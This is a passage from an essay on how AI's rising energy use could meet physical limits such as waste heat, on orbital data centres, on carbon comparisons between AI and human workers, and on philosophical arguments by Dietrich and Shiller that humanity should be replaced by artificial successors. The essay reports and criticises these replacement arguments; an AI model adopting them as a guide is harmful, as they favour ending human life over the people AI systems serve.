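*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates how AI could bring such limits closer. Nachtrieb is at MIT's business school. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that plans to put data centres in orbit and could gain from the paper's suggestion that people should collect solar energy in space. The calculations do not depend on that suggestion.

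In their model, energy demand after t years is D₀e^(rt), where D₀ is today's demand and r is the growth rate. Demand reaches a given limit after t = k/r years, where k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that limit to today's demand. Tripling the growth rate cuts the time to reach a fixed limit to a third, but making the limit a thousand times higher adds only 6.9 to k.

Nachtrieb and Smith report that AI's electricity use has grown by 12.7% a year since 2015 and by 15% a year over the last five years, compared with about 2.9% for all electricity. They expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. At their own rates, this would happen slightly later, in about 2056, if AI starts from its 1.5% share in 2024 and grows by 15% a year while other demand grows by 2%.

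They then apply several growth rates to the world's entire energy use, 633 billion billion joules a year. These are the results for the slowest and the fastest:

| Limit | Years at 1% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Demand equals all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 910 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100°C | 1,000 | 67 |
| Fusion uses up the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans | 1,930 | 147 |
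| Demand equals the Sun's entire output | 3,060 | 204 |
| Reaching new stars fast enough would require travel faster than light | 4,360 | 237 |

The 67-year figure is too early as a forecast for AI, because AI used only about 0.25% of the world's energy in 2024, assuming electricity is about a sixth of all energy use. Growing at 15% a year, AI would need 40 years to match today's total energy use, so boiling would be more than a century away. But living things would be harmed well before the Earth reached 100°C. The equations also start from an Earth without a greenhouse effect, at about −18°C. Starting from the real 15°C would bring boiling forward by about five years at 15% growth.

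Nachtrieb and Smith also run a simulation in which solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100 and the oceans' deuterium runs out in 2200. The simulation leaves out climate change. With AI's demand growing at 15%, waste heat would boil the oceans before fusion could use up their deuterium.

### Solar power

Solar power heats the planet less than fusion does, because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. The extra heat comes only from light that the ground would have reflected and the panels absorb. If panels with albedo Aₛ absorb a power P, Balbi and Lingam's formula for the extra heat is:

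Qₛ = P × (A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

For perfectly black panels on ground of average brightness, this comes to 0.3P. Fusion would add the full P.

The formula makes solar power look somewhat better than it is, because it counts all the absorbed light as useful energy. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light that hits it and turns 20% into electricity, on ground that used to reflect 30%. The site then absorbs an extra 20% of the sunlight, so each watt of electricity comes with about one watt of extra heat. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would release 2.5 watts of heat for each watt it supplied. Panels add the least heat where the ground was already dark, as in a forest, but there they would replace the forest.

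If black panels covered the whole planet, they would warm it by about 27 degrees, though most life on the surface would already have died from lack of light. Successors using solar power would therefore run short of room for panels before they overheated the Earth. They could use mirrors in space to send down extra sunlight, but all the energy in that light would heat the Earth, as energy from fusion does.

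Successors could also offset waste heat by blocking some sunlight, with reflective particles in the air or shades in space. To cancel the 20 watts that correspond to 6 degrees of warming, they would have to block about 9% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. This would leave less sunlight for plants and solar panels.

### Efficiency

Better computers would do the same work with less heat, but physics sets a minimum. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 15°C, this minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

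Present computers use far more energy than the theoretical minimum for erasing information. *Orbital AI Computing* (Sarwar, Jiang and Chen, 2026) reports that the DGX H100, a server for AI work, draws 10.2 kilowatts and can do 32 million billion simple operations a second. That is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erased 100 bits, the server would be using about a million times the minimum.

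A millionfold gain in efficiency could not be repeated. If the amount of computing kept growing by 15% a year, energy use would return to its old level after about 100 years. At 1% growth, this would take about 1,400 years. A smaller saving, such as cutting waste heat to a tenth, delays every date by about 230 years at 1% growth and by 16 years at 15%. Efficiency may also speed up growth, since people tend to use more of something when it gets cheaper.

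Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle get below the Landauer limit. But real machines make errors, and correcting them erases bits, so these computers would still produce some heat, and that heat would grow with the amount of computing.

### Whether growth would continue

All these dates assume that growth never stops, which is the weakest part of the argument. Balbi and Lingam themselves write that a civilization might grow until it destroys itself, slow down or stop growing, or move its energy use into space. A collapse short of extinction would also cut energy use and delay these dates.

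Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI's growth well before the Earth overheats. Electricity might become too expensive, chips might become more efficient, or there might be too little new human-written text to train larger models. None of these would necessarily stop successors, who might keep growing because of competition or because their goals had no upper limit.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) examines ten scenarios for the Earth a thousand years from now. In all ten, energy use stays below a limit set by the available sunlight. According to Balbi and Lingam, energy use has stopped growing in five of the ten, while in another, AI systems spread into space and their energy use grows by 1% a year. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), a paper on the same scenarios, adds that thermodynamics may make the limit unreachable. The scenarios show that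 a technological future without endless growth is coherent, but not that it is likely, because their results depend on their designers' assumptions.

Staying below the ceiling is also not enough to protect living things. The 20 watts per square metre that would warm the Earth by 6 degrees equal only 6% of the sunlight that reaches it. Whether living things are protected depends on the level at which energy use settles. If successors stopped at 100 times today's level, their waste heat would warm the Earth by about 1.2 degrees. At 1,000 times, the warming would be more than 11 degrees.

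### Moving computers into orbit

Successors could keep growing without overheating the Earth if they did their computing elsewhere, and companies have begun to try this. The startup Starcloud launched an Nvidia AI chip in November 2025 and trained a small model in orbit. Google followed in October 2026 with a satellite that carries four chips, which together have about the power of one server. They can run for about 15 minutes before they have to cool down, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*

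SpaceX's plans are much larger. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, allowed the company to launch Starmind, a system of up to a million data-centre satellites. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite business, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed the application. According to Engadget's *SpaceX gets FCC approval to deploy 1 million satellites*, the deadlines are one satellite by 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040. An earlier FCC notice (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the project as a first step towards a civilization that can "harness the Sun's full power".

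Cooling is one obstacle, because a computer in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. Physical limits on radiation determine how large and hot the radiators must be. The astrophysicist Adam Becker told the Associated Press that these limits mean the plan will not work, but they do not rule it out. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes satellites that generate up to 250 kilowatts and have 110 square metres of double-sided radiator. To radiate 250 kilowatts from both sides, the radiators would have to average about 100°C, which is hot for computer chips. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena 2026) gives a rule of thumb that would require about 300 square metres.

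Cost is also an obstacle to computing in orbit. Google thinks it could become practical around 2035 if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* Launch prices are now between $1,500 and $2,900 per kilogram.

SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) calls orbital data centres the most ecologically sustainable option because they need no land, cooling water or grid power. Whether they reduce carbon emissions depends on what they replace. Sarwar and colleagues estimate that AI hardware in orbit causes 161 to 266 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour over its lifetime, compared with 34 grams for hardware on Earth powered by solar panels and batteries. Most data centres are not powered this way. *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025) also finds that orbit is considerably worse. *Tether-Based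 Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, but it compares orbit with gas power, at about 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, assumes much lighter hardware and counts only direct emissions. Together, these figures suggest that computing in orbit is cleaner than computing on Earth with gas power, but dirtier than computing on Earth with solar power.

The satellites would also do a new kind of damage when they burned up. In their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026), the campaign groups DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility estimate that 200,000 of SpaceX's satellites would re-enter the atmosphere every year if each lasted five years. The groups ask the FCC to study all such projects together before licensing any,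 including Blue Origin's plan for 51,600 satellites. They also warn that light reflected by the satellites could disturb nocturnal animals and birds that navigate by the stars.

*Space Sustainability* (2026) warns that aluminium oxide from burning satellites could slow the recovery of the ozone layer, and that the effects of several other metals are almost unstudied. In a US government simulation of 10,000 tonnes of re-entering satellites a year, however, the springtime ozone hole weakened. But *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) compares that amount with Elon Musk's goal of one to ten million tonnes a year, at least 100 times as much. SpaceX acknowledges gaps in the science and says that it will start with far fewer satellites and adjust as it learns more.

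Satellites in low orbit would still send some of their waste heat to the Earth. From 500 to 1,000 kilometres up, the Earth fills between a quarter and a third of the view in all directions, so about that share of a satellite's heat would reach the planet unless engineers pointed the radiators away. This heat is negligible for Starmind, but successors that used thousands of times more energy would have to move farther out.

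Starmind is also small compared with the growth in energy use it would have to absorb. A million satellites at 250 kilowatts each would generate 250 billion watts, or just over 1% of the energy people use now. If total energy use grew by 1% a year and all the growth went into orbit, people would have to launch another Starmind every 15 months, as well as replace the satellites that wore out. If energy use grew by 15% a year, they would have to launch twelve in the first year and more each year after that.

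Successors would have much more room and far more sunlight to collect farther from the Earth. If their energy use grew by 1% a year, they would take more than 2,000 years to go from using as much energy as reaches the Earth from the Sun to using the Sun's whole output. At 15% a year, they would take about 140 years. If their collectors surrounded the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, the Earth would go dark and freeze unless they left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

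## Measured footprints of AI and of people

AI systems already do some of the same work as people, so researchers can compare their emissions directly. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) started this comparison with *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, which found that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less greenhouse gas than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image. UC Irvine's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?* reports that an early version set off a debate among AI researchers in 2023. If such ratios held for everything people do, machines could match humanity's output with a tiny fraction of its emissions.

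### How the study counted emissions

Tomlinson and colleagues used a simple form of life-cycle assessment, which adds up the environmental effects of a product or activity from start to finish. They began with everything a person emits in a year. An average US resident emits about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. That averages 1.7 kilograms for every hour of the year. A writer who produces 300 words an hour needs 50 minutes for a 250-word page, so writing the page accounts for about 1,400 grams. For a resident of India, who emits 1.9 tonnes a year, the figure is about 180 grams.

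The estimate for ChatGPT includes emissions from both training and running the model. Training GPT-3, the model OpenAI first based ChatGPT on, emitted about 552 tonnes. Assuming monthly retraining and 10 million queries a day, each query's share of the training emissions is 1.84 grams. Running the query adds 0.38 grams, for a total of 2.2. Most of that total depends on the assumptions about retraining and use. With 100 million queries a day, the share from training would fall to 0.18 grams.

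The paper gives a ratio of 1,100 between an American writer and ChatGPT, but dividing 1,400 by 2.2 gives about 640. Its image ratios follow from its figures. An illustrator who charges $62.50 an hour and $200 for a picture spends 3.2 hours on it, and an American emits 5,500 grams in that time. That is 2,500 times the 2.2 grams for DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator.

Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that an American who spends a minute typing the request for a page and four seconds waiting for it emits about 30 grams in that time, some 15 times as much as the AI. Their ratios leave out these emissions. Including them would raise the AI page's total to about 32 grams and lower the ratio of the human page's emissions to the AI page's from 640 to 44.

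### Whether a person's whole life belongs in the sum

Stefan Pauliuk, who works on life-cycle assessment, criticized the method in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*. A person's yearly emissions include holiday travel, home heating and public services, which Pauliuk argues are not part of writing a page. Food and office space would be fair to count. Pauliuk adds that people often ask an AI for several versions before getting a usable one, and that the study leaves out much of the data centre, including its memory, network switches, cooling and buildings.

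Pauliuk still expects AI to emit much less per page. The emissions left out of AI's total probably matter less than how the person's emissions are counted. Ten attempts at a page would raise ChatGPT's total to only 22 grams. Excluding holidays and heating from the writer's 1,400 grams could change the ratio far more.

A deeper problem with using the ratio to forecast what machines would do for the climate is that Tomlinson and colleagues' ratios are attributional. An attributional life-cycle assessment divides existing emissions among activities, while a consequential one estimates how emissions would change if people acted differently. A writer who hands a page to ChatGPT still eats and heats a home, so those emissions continue.

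The table shows the consequences for an American writer. The calculations assume that the 1,400 grams include Tomlinson and colleagues' estimate of 27 grams for running a laptop, and that a petrol car emits 400 grams a mile.

| What happens in the 50 minutes | Emissions (grams) |
|---|---|
| The writer writes the page on a laptop | 1,400 |
| ChatGPT writes it, and the writer shuts the laptop and rests | 1,375 |
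| ChatGPT writes it, and the writer does other work on the laptop | 1,402 |
| ChatGPT writes it, and the writer goes for an extra four-mile drive | 2,975 |
| ChatGPT writes it, and the writer does not exist | 2.2 |
| Nobody writes it, and the writer does not exist | 0 |

If the machine writes the page while the writer rests, emissions fall by 25 grams, less than 2% of the original total. The full saving requires that the writer not exist, so reading the ratio as a saving assumes that the machine replaces the person and not just the person's work. Even then, the machine's efficiency contributes nothing to the saving, because emissions would be slightly lower still if the page were never written.

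Three of the original authors and another researcher defend the method in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024). They argue that hiring a person means "renting a portion of that person's life" and that the employer should answer for what the person emits during working hours. Wages pay for a worker's whole life, not just the calories burned in typing.

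They also made a more cautious comparison, counting only the emissions from an American's share of electricity for a 500-word page, about 800 grams, instead of the 2,700 grams from all sources. They compared this with Llama-3-70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, which uses about 0.02 kilowatt-hours for the page. It emits 7.6 grams, which they doubled to 15 to allow for making the hardware. By this count, the American emits 53 times as much as the model and uses 44 times as much energy. For a resident of India the energy ratio is only 3.4, and they warn that larger models could use more energy than human labour there.

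The argument about renting is a reasonable way to decide who is responsible for emissions, but it does not show that the emissions stop when the rental ends. Lost wages might force the writer to consume less, but the employer can spend the money saved. By Ren and colleagues' figures, the page costs $12.08 from a person paid the American minimum wage and about 8 cents from an AI. The American economy emits very roughly 170 grams of carbon dioxide per dollar of output, so spending the $12 difference elsewhere in that economy would emit about 2,000 grams.

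Neither team proposes getting rid of people. Tomlinson and colleagues recommend that people and AI work together, and acknowledge that what people do with the time they save may also harm the environment. Ren and colleagues consider a straightforward replacement of workers unlikely. If machines did push people out of work and people had fewer children as a result, as in the gradual routes to replacement, the full saving could eventually occur. But it would come from the smaller population, and would be just as large if machines had not taken over any writing.

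AI can cut emissions without any fall in the number of people when it removes an activity that causes emissions. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a study in which AI screening for diabetic eye disease caused much lower emissions than hospital appointments, mainly because patients no longer had to travel.

### Why programming studies reach the opposite result

Cheung, Kaul and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development*, found that programming with AI help emits 32.7 times more than programming by hand. Their figure for the AI, about 2.4 grams a query, is almost the same as Tomlinson and colleagues'. The results differ because Cheung, Kaul and colleagues count only the human's laptop, which draws 4 watts and emits between 0.12 and 0.68 grams per task, and not the emissions of the person using it.

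At Tomlinson and colleagues' rate, an average American emits 0.68 grams in about a second and a half. Counting the emissions from the programmer's life would reverse the result for any task that takes more than a few minutes. The result also depends on the laptop. If it drew 75 watts, as Tomlinson and colleagues assume, the human's emissions would be between 2 and 13 grams a task, close to the emissions from a few AI queries.

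Cheung and colleagues come closer to measuring what changes when someone starts using AI, because the programmer exists either way. But they tested GPT-4, which failed at some of the tasks, and its successors are far better. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems in the finals of the leading university programming contest (Ticong, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*, 2025). The emissions from training are also hard to assign to a single query. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026), whose author also worked on the coding study, calls the tools for estimating them very limited.

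Newer AI systems can do larger jobs, and they use more energy on each one. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) estimates how much electricity coding agents, which work through a task in many steps, use to try to fix real software. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex used about 29 watt-hours per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 42, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini used 2.3. GPT-4.1-mini also had the lowest emissions per successful repair, although it succeeded less often than GPT-5.3-codex.

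Those 29 to 42 watt-hours would run Cheung and colleagues' laptop for seven to ten hours. If we count only the laptop's energy use, the agent saves energy on repairs that would take a person more than about a working day. The agent breaks even on a repair that would take a person about a minute if we count the programmer's whole footprint.

### Altman's comparison with raising a child

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered a question about AI's energy needs in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". He counted about 20 years of life and the food eaten in that time, as well as the evolution of the 100 billion people who had ever lived. He thought a fair comparison would be between the energy a trained AI uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses, and said AI had "probably" already caught up on that measure (Quiroz-Gutierrez,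 *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, 2026).

Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, less than the energy an average American uses in 20 years. Ren and colleagues' figures put that person's use at about 88 megawatt-hours of energy of all kinds a year, or about 1,760 over 20 years. Later models need much more than GPT-3 did, but one model can serve millions of people.

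The comparison between training AI and raising people is weaker as a guide to what anyone should do. Using AI does not recover the energy already used to raise today's adults. Only having fewer children would save the energy of "training" future humans, so here too AI saves energy only if people are absent. Including evolution in the comparison does not favour either side, because AI models learned from text written by people, who are themselves products of evolution.

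Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the Indian software company Zoho, objected to equating a technology with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. His objection is moral, so it would stand even if Altman's arithmetic were correct.

Whether Altman's claim about single questions holds depends on the question, the model and how much of a person's energy use is counted. In June 2025 Altman put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, the University of Rhode Island's AI Lab estimated 18 watt-hours per GPT-5 query, as Chang reported for the technology news site DigiTimes. The table converts these figures, and those for the coding agents, into the time a person takes to use the same energy. It assumes 20 watts for a brain, 100 watts for a whole body and 2,500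 watts for everything an average person uses.

| AI task | Brain only | Whole body | All energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT query (Altman, 0.34 Wh) | 1 minute | 12 seconds | half a second |
| GPT-5 query (Rhode Island, 18 Wh) | 55 minutes | 11 minutes | 26 seconds |
| Software repair (GPT-5.3-codex, 29 Wh) | 1.5 hours | 18 minutes | 42 seconds |
| Software repair (Claude Opus 4.6, 42 Wh) | 2 hours | 25 minutes | 1 minute |

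Altman is probably right about a task like drafting a page, which takes a person most of an hour, if the model uses little energy. But a person who already knows the answer to a question may use less energy than the AI, at least if we count only the energy the body uses.

The range from 0.34 to 18 watt-hours is wide partly because models that reason at length before answering generate much more text, most of which the user never reads. Popular Science's *Certain AI prompts generate 50x more CO₂ than others* describes tests of 14 models in which some reasoning models emitted up to 50 times as much CO₂ as concise ones. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites measurements of about 0.42 watt-hours for a short query to GPT-4o and more than 33 watt-hours for a long query to a reasoning model. Two of those long queries would use as much electricity as Ren and colleagues assign to a resident of India writing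 a 500-word page.

Outside estimates of AI's energy use may also be too high. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains that small test set-ups use more energy per query than a large service, which handles many queries at once. Companies' own averages, by contrast, understate the energy that long queries use.

### Why total use rises as each task gets cheaper

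AI's effect on the climate depends on its total electricity use, whatever a single query uses. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. This was 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours used worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). In April 2026 the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. By November the agency had raised its projection to 1,000, with AI-focused centres causing about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

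The IEA expects emissions linked to data centres to rise by 70% by 2030, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. Their electricity use would double in the same period, so emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 15%. In 2030, gas would supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres. Coal would supply about half of the electricity for China's AI centres, and renewables would supply about 70% in the European Union.

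The figures for water come from industry. Altman called claims that ChatGPT uses gallons per query "totally insane" and said its data centres had largely stopped using evaporative cooling. But Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a report by the water technology company Xylem and the research firm Global Water Intelligence, according to which 56% of the world's data centres still use some form of evaporative cooling. The report forecasts that AI's yearly water use will grow by about 30 trillion litres, or 130%, by 2050. Most of the growth would come from chip factories, whose use would rise from 4.1 trillion litres to 29.3 trillion.

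AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, even as AI became more efficient at a rate that the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* calls unprecedented in the history of energy. Enlit World, an energy industry news site, reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If energy per task fell to a tenth and total use still rose by half, AI systems must have done about fifteen times as much work.

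A rebound effect occurs when lower prices encourage extra use, which cancels some or all of the saving. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because efficient engines were worth using in more places. With AI, more people are sending queries, and they are asking for larger tasks. Having GPT-5.3-codex repair one piece of software uses almost nine times as much electricity as sending ten short queries at 0.34 watt-hours each. Efficiency did not cause all of the growth, because better models and heavy investment would have increased use anyway.

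AI could still reduce total emissions if it cut more elsewhere in the economy than it produced. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) tested this by adding AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. AI's applications cut some emissions in the model, but the build-up of computing hardware added more, so AI made warming worse unless governments tightened climate policy. The result assumes weak climate policy to begin with, including an average carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020, rising by 2.5% a year.

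### From present systems to successors

Today's AI adds to humanity's footprint because people build, run and use it. Machine successors would live without people, so their footprint would have to include work that present comparisons leave out. Tomlinson and colleagues, for example, exclude the footprint of the engineers who make AI, just as they exclude that of a writer's parents. Machine successors would have to mine their own metals, make their own chips and repair their own power stations.

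The energy that a page takes is also a poor guide to the energy that a digital mind would need, because nobody knows how much computing such a mind would take. A single AI server, the DGX H100, uses as much power as four average people do for all purposes. If each mind needed a whole server, replacing every person with one such mind would quadruple energy use, before counting cooling and factories. If a hundred minds could share a server, each would use about 100 watts, roughly what a human body uses.

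The measurements partly support the case for successors. Most of the 2,500 watts a person uses goes on heating, transport, food and goods, much of which a machine could do without. Machines would also not need farms, which take up almost half of the world's habitable land and have destroyed more wild habitat than any data centre has. Carbon comparisons do not count this saving in land.

But reducing the resources that thinking takes has so far led to much more thinking, and successors might likewise make more minds if each one took fewer resources. Human demand has some limits, since people have only so much money and can read only so many pages in a day. Machines that wrote pages for one another would not be limited by how much people can read, and AI agents that work without a person reading every step have already begun to loosen that limit.

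## Moral arguments for replacing humanity

Using fewer resources than humans would not in itself give machines a claim to the planet. People could waste less or have fewer children, and a frugal humanity might do little harm to other life. Anyone who thinks humanity should be replaced therefore needs a moral argument as well as an ecological one.

### Dietrich's case against humans

Dietrich argues that people do too much harm and cannot learn to stop. Writing in 2007, he reports that many biologists thought up to a fifth of all species could die out within 30 years, and that the biologist E. O. Wilson expected half to disappear within a century if the destruction continued at the same rate. He likens people to asteroids. He thinks one can argue that humanity ought to end itself soon, given the damage and how entrenched the behaviour behind it is.

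People also harm one another, and Dietrich traces much of this to evolution. His main examples are child abuse and rape. He cites research that found having a stepfather was the best predictor of whether a child would be abused or killed, and compares this with male langur monkeys, which kill the previous male's infants when they take over a troop. His discussion of rape relies on *A Natural History of Rape*, a much-disputed book that treats rape as an adaptation or a by-product of adaptations for mating. Dietrich argues that if such conduct is part of human nature, education will either fail or require draconian measures.

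Dietrich thinks that art and science used to be a good enough reason to keep humanity going, but that AI has removed it. Once researchers have worked out the algorithms that govern the human mind, they could build machines that keep the good parts and leave out at least some of the bad. He calls these machines "Homo sapiens 2.0". They would follow the best human moral theories and value themselves and all other life equally, and people could then bow out with some dignity.

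The two halves of this case are poorly connected. Rape and child abuse are terrible, but they do not drive species extinct. People cause extinctions mainly by farming, hunting and fishing to meet ordinary wants such as food. A machine with no violent impulses would still need materials and energy, and it could clear a forest to get them. The machines' equal regard for other species would protect the forest, but people who acquired the same regard would protect it too.

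Evolved inclinations can also be changed. Murder is many times more common in some countries than in others, although people everywhere have much the same genes, so laws and customs must make a large difference. The stepfather statistic compares rates, so it could be true even if nearly all stepfathers were harmless.

Dietrich's engineering plan, to find the mind's algorithms and delete the cruel ones, is also dated. Developers instead train today's AI systems largely on human writing, which includes cruelty. It may still be possible to keep only what is good in people, but nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

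Much of Dietrich's essay deals with a different worry, that good machines might be dull. To keep them free of prejudice, their makers would raise them as strict scientific materialists. They would know that thunder is a shock wave from air heated by lightning, and would never have mistaken it for Thor's hammer. They could feel awe, but nothing would prompt it. Without awe they would make no art or profound science, and they might improve themselves until they were a race of serene Buddhas and then stop. Dietrich calls this Weinberg's Problem, after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it seems.

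Dietrich replies that people will face the same problem as their own science advances, so keeping humans would not avoid it. He also thinks philosophy would rescue the machines. They would be conscious but unable to explain consciousness, and they would not know whether acts are right because of their results or because of the kind of acts they are. Philosophers, unlike biologists and physicists, still treat Aristotle as a colleague because his philosophical questions remain open. Dietrich expects machines to notice how hard these questions are to settle and to wonder why.

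This reply works only if philosophy remains unsolved even for better minds than ours, and if machines find that moving rather than merely annoying. Dietrich says only that such puzzlement "can turn to wonder". Still, the objection is about culture, and the machines' dullness would not matter to other animals. It starts from the concession that the machines would be good stewards of the Earth.

### Shiller's argument

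Dietrich's argument would lose most of its force if people reformed. The philosopher Derek Shiller's argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) would apply even to well-behaved people, because it compares them with what could exist in their place. It can be set out in five steps.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love and joy.
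2. It will be comparatively easy to make these minds without human defects such as ageing, cruelty, prejudice and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that support people could support artificial creatures with better lives.
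5. Therefore, once such creatures are possible, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the resources to them. Shiller calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Shiller assumes the first two steps, though he gives some reasons for them. Engineers already reproduce some of what neurons do, so a machine with enough artificial neurons in the right structure should behave as a person does. He grants that it is debatable whether the machine would also have experiences. Humans have defects because evolution favoured traits that helped their ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, and a designer need not copy these defects.

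Shiller defends the third step by comparing it with a principle that most people already accept. Under the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, it is wrong for people to improve their own lives by imposing far greater burdens on future generations, even if doing so changes who is born. This explains why it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for profit, even though many of the victims would not exist without that decision. He argues that nobody who accepts this principle can reasonably reject the third step.

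Shiller doubts that it matters in itself whether a generation does harm by wrecking the future or merely allows things to be worse by failing to improve it. He thinks the distinction seems to matter because people who do harm often intend it, and neither principle mentions intentions.

One might say instead that it is wrong to lower people's well-being but permissible not to raise it. But choices with distant effects usually change which people will exist, and so lower no particular person's well-being (the non-identity problem). The choice is only between a population with more well-being and one with less, so a rule against choosing the worse-off population is also a rule for choosing the better-off one. Forbidding only changes for the worse from the path that history is already on does not help, because in such cases the path depends on what people decide.

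Shiller's last defence is practical. Most policies with distant effects help in some ways and harm in others. If benefits to future people counted for nothing, even a very good policy with a few bad side effects would be forbidden.

This shows that future benefits must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms. Over a long enough period the difference may not matter. In the earlier example, ten children would enjoy 500 good years in total and ten digital minds would enjoy 600. Suppose that the ten living people's disappointment at having digital minds instead of children was as bad as losing 50 good years, and that future benefits had only a tenth of the weight of present harms. Each new generation of digital minds would add 100 good years, which would count as 10. The gains would match the harm after five generations and exceed it from the sixth. Shiller similarly says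 that the reasons for replacement come from all later generations, not just the next one. But the losses from a mistake would also recur in every generation, for example if the machines turned out to feel nothing.

The argument also avoids McMahan's objection to replaceability, because Shiller does not propose killing anyone. He asks people only to create one kind of successor instead of another, which is the choice at issue in the non-identity cases.

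Shiller finds support in procreative beneficence, a principle that the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001 for parents who use medical selection. Under this principle, parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one whose life they expect to go best. Shiller reasons that if an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, parents should choose the artificial child, and that it is morally irrelevant that nobody gives birth to it. This is a bigger extension of the principle than it looks, because selecting among embryos still produces a new generation of humans, whereas there would be none if every couple chose an artificial child. A person could think each couple's choice was harmless and still regret their combined result.

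### How the extinction would happen

Shiller does not want anyone to impose replacement on people who object, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could end if one generation had only artificial children, or it could dwindle, with each generation much smaller than the last. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial descendants. He also leaves open whether replacement is a duty. People may have a right to decide what kind of children to have, and he would not bar anyone from having natural ones. He claims only that replacing itself would be the "good and decent" thing for humanity to do.

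These limits make the thesis much more humane, but they also make extinction unlikely. Suppose 99% of people agreed with Shiller and had no children, while the other 1%, about 80 million people, had four children per couple and raised them to do the same. Their numbers would double every generation and pass eight billion in the seventh, about two centuries later. By then, machines might have taken the land and food they would need, but that would come close to the force Shiller rules out.

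The principle supports extinction only if humanity can die out in relative comfort. Many people want grandchildren very much, and if the last generations felt that their lives had lost their point, that condition might not be met.

### Objections that Shiller answers

Some philosophers hold that imperfection makes human lives better, because achievement requires a real chance of failure and easy happiness can be shallow. Shiller accepts much of this, but he thinks it very unlikely that evolution produced exactly the right amount of misery, and he notes that nobody feels lucky to be susceptible to cancer. If some failings improve a life, designers could include them by making creatures that die, gamble too much, or look for love and usually fail to find it because of their own insecurities. This answers the objection, but designers would have to give a creature troubles for its own good, and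 the creature might disagree about how many it needed.

A more hopeful objection is that medicine and genetic engineering could perfect people instead. Shiller replies that starting afresh will probably be easier, because the human body was not designed for easy repair, and genes and surroundings interact in such complicated ways that curing one fault may cause another. Even perfect humans would have large bodies that need a lot of food, while artificial creatures might need far less. Feeding people has already turned much of the Earth's surface into farmland.

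That last point depends on what a digital mind would need, which is still unknown, but not on how fast medicine advances. If uploading preserved the person, it would also change the comparison, because people could have cheap bodies themselves and would not need to be replaced by strangers.

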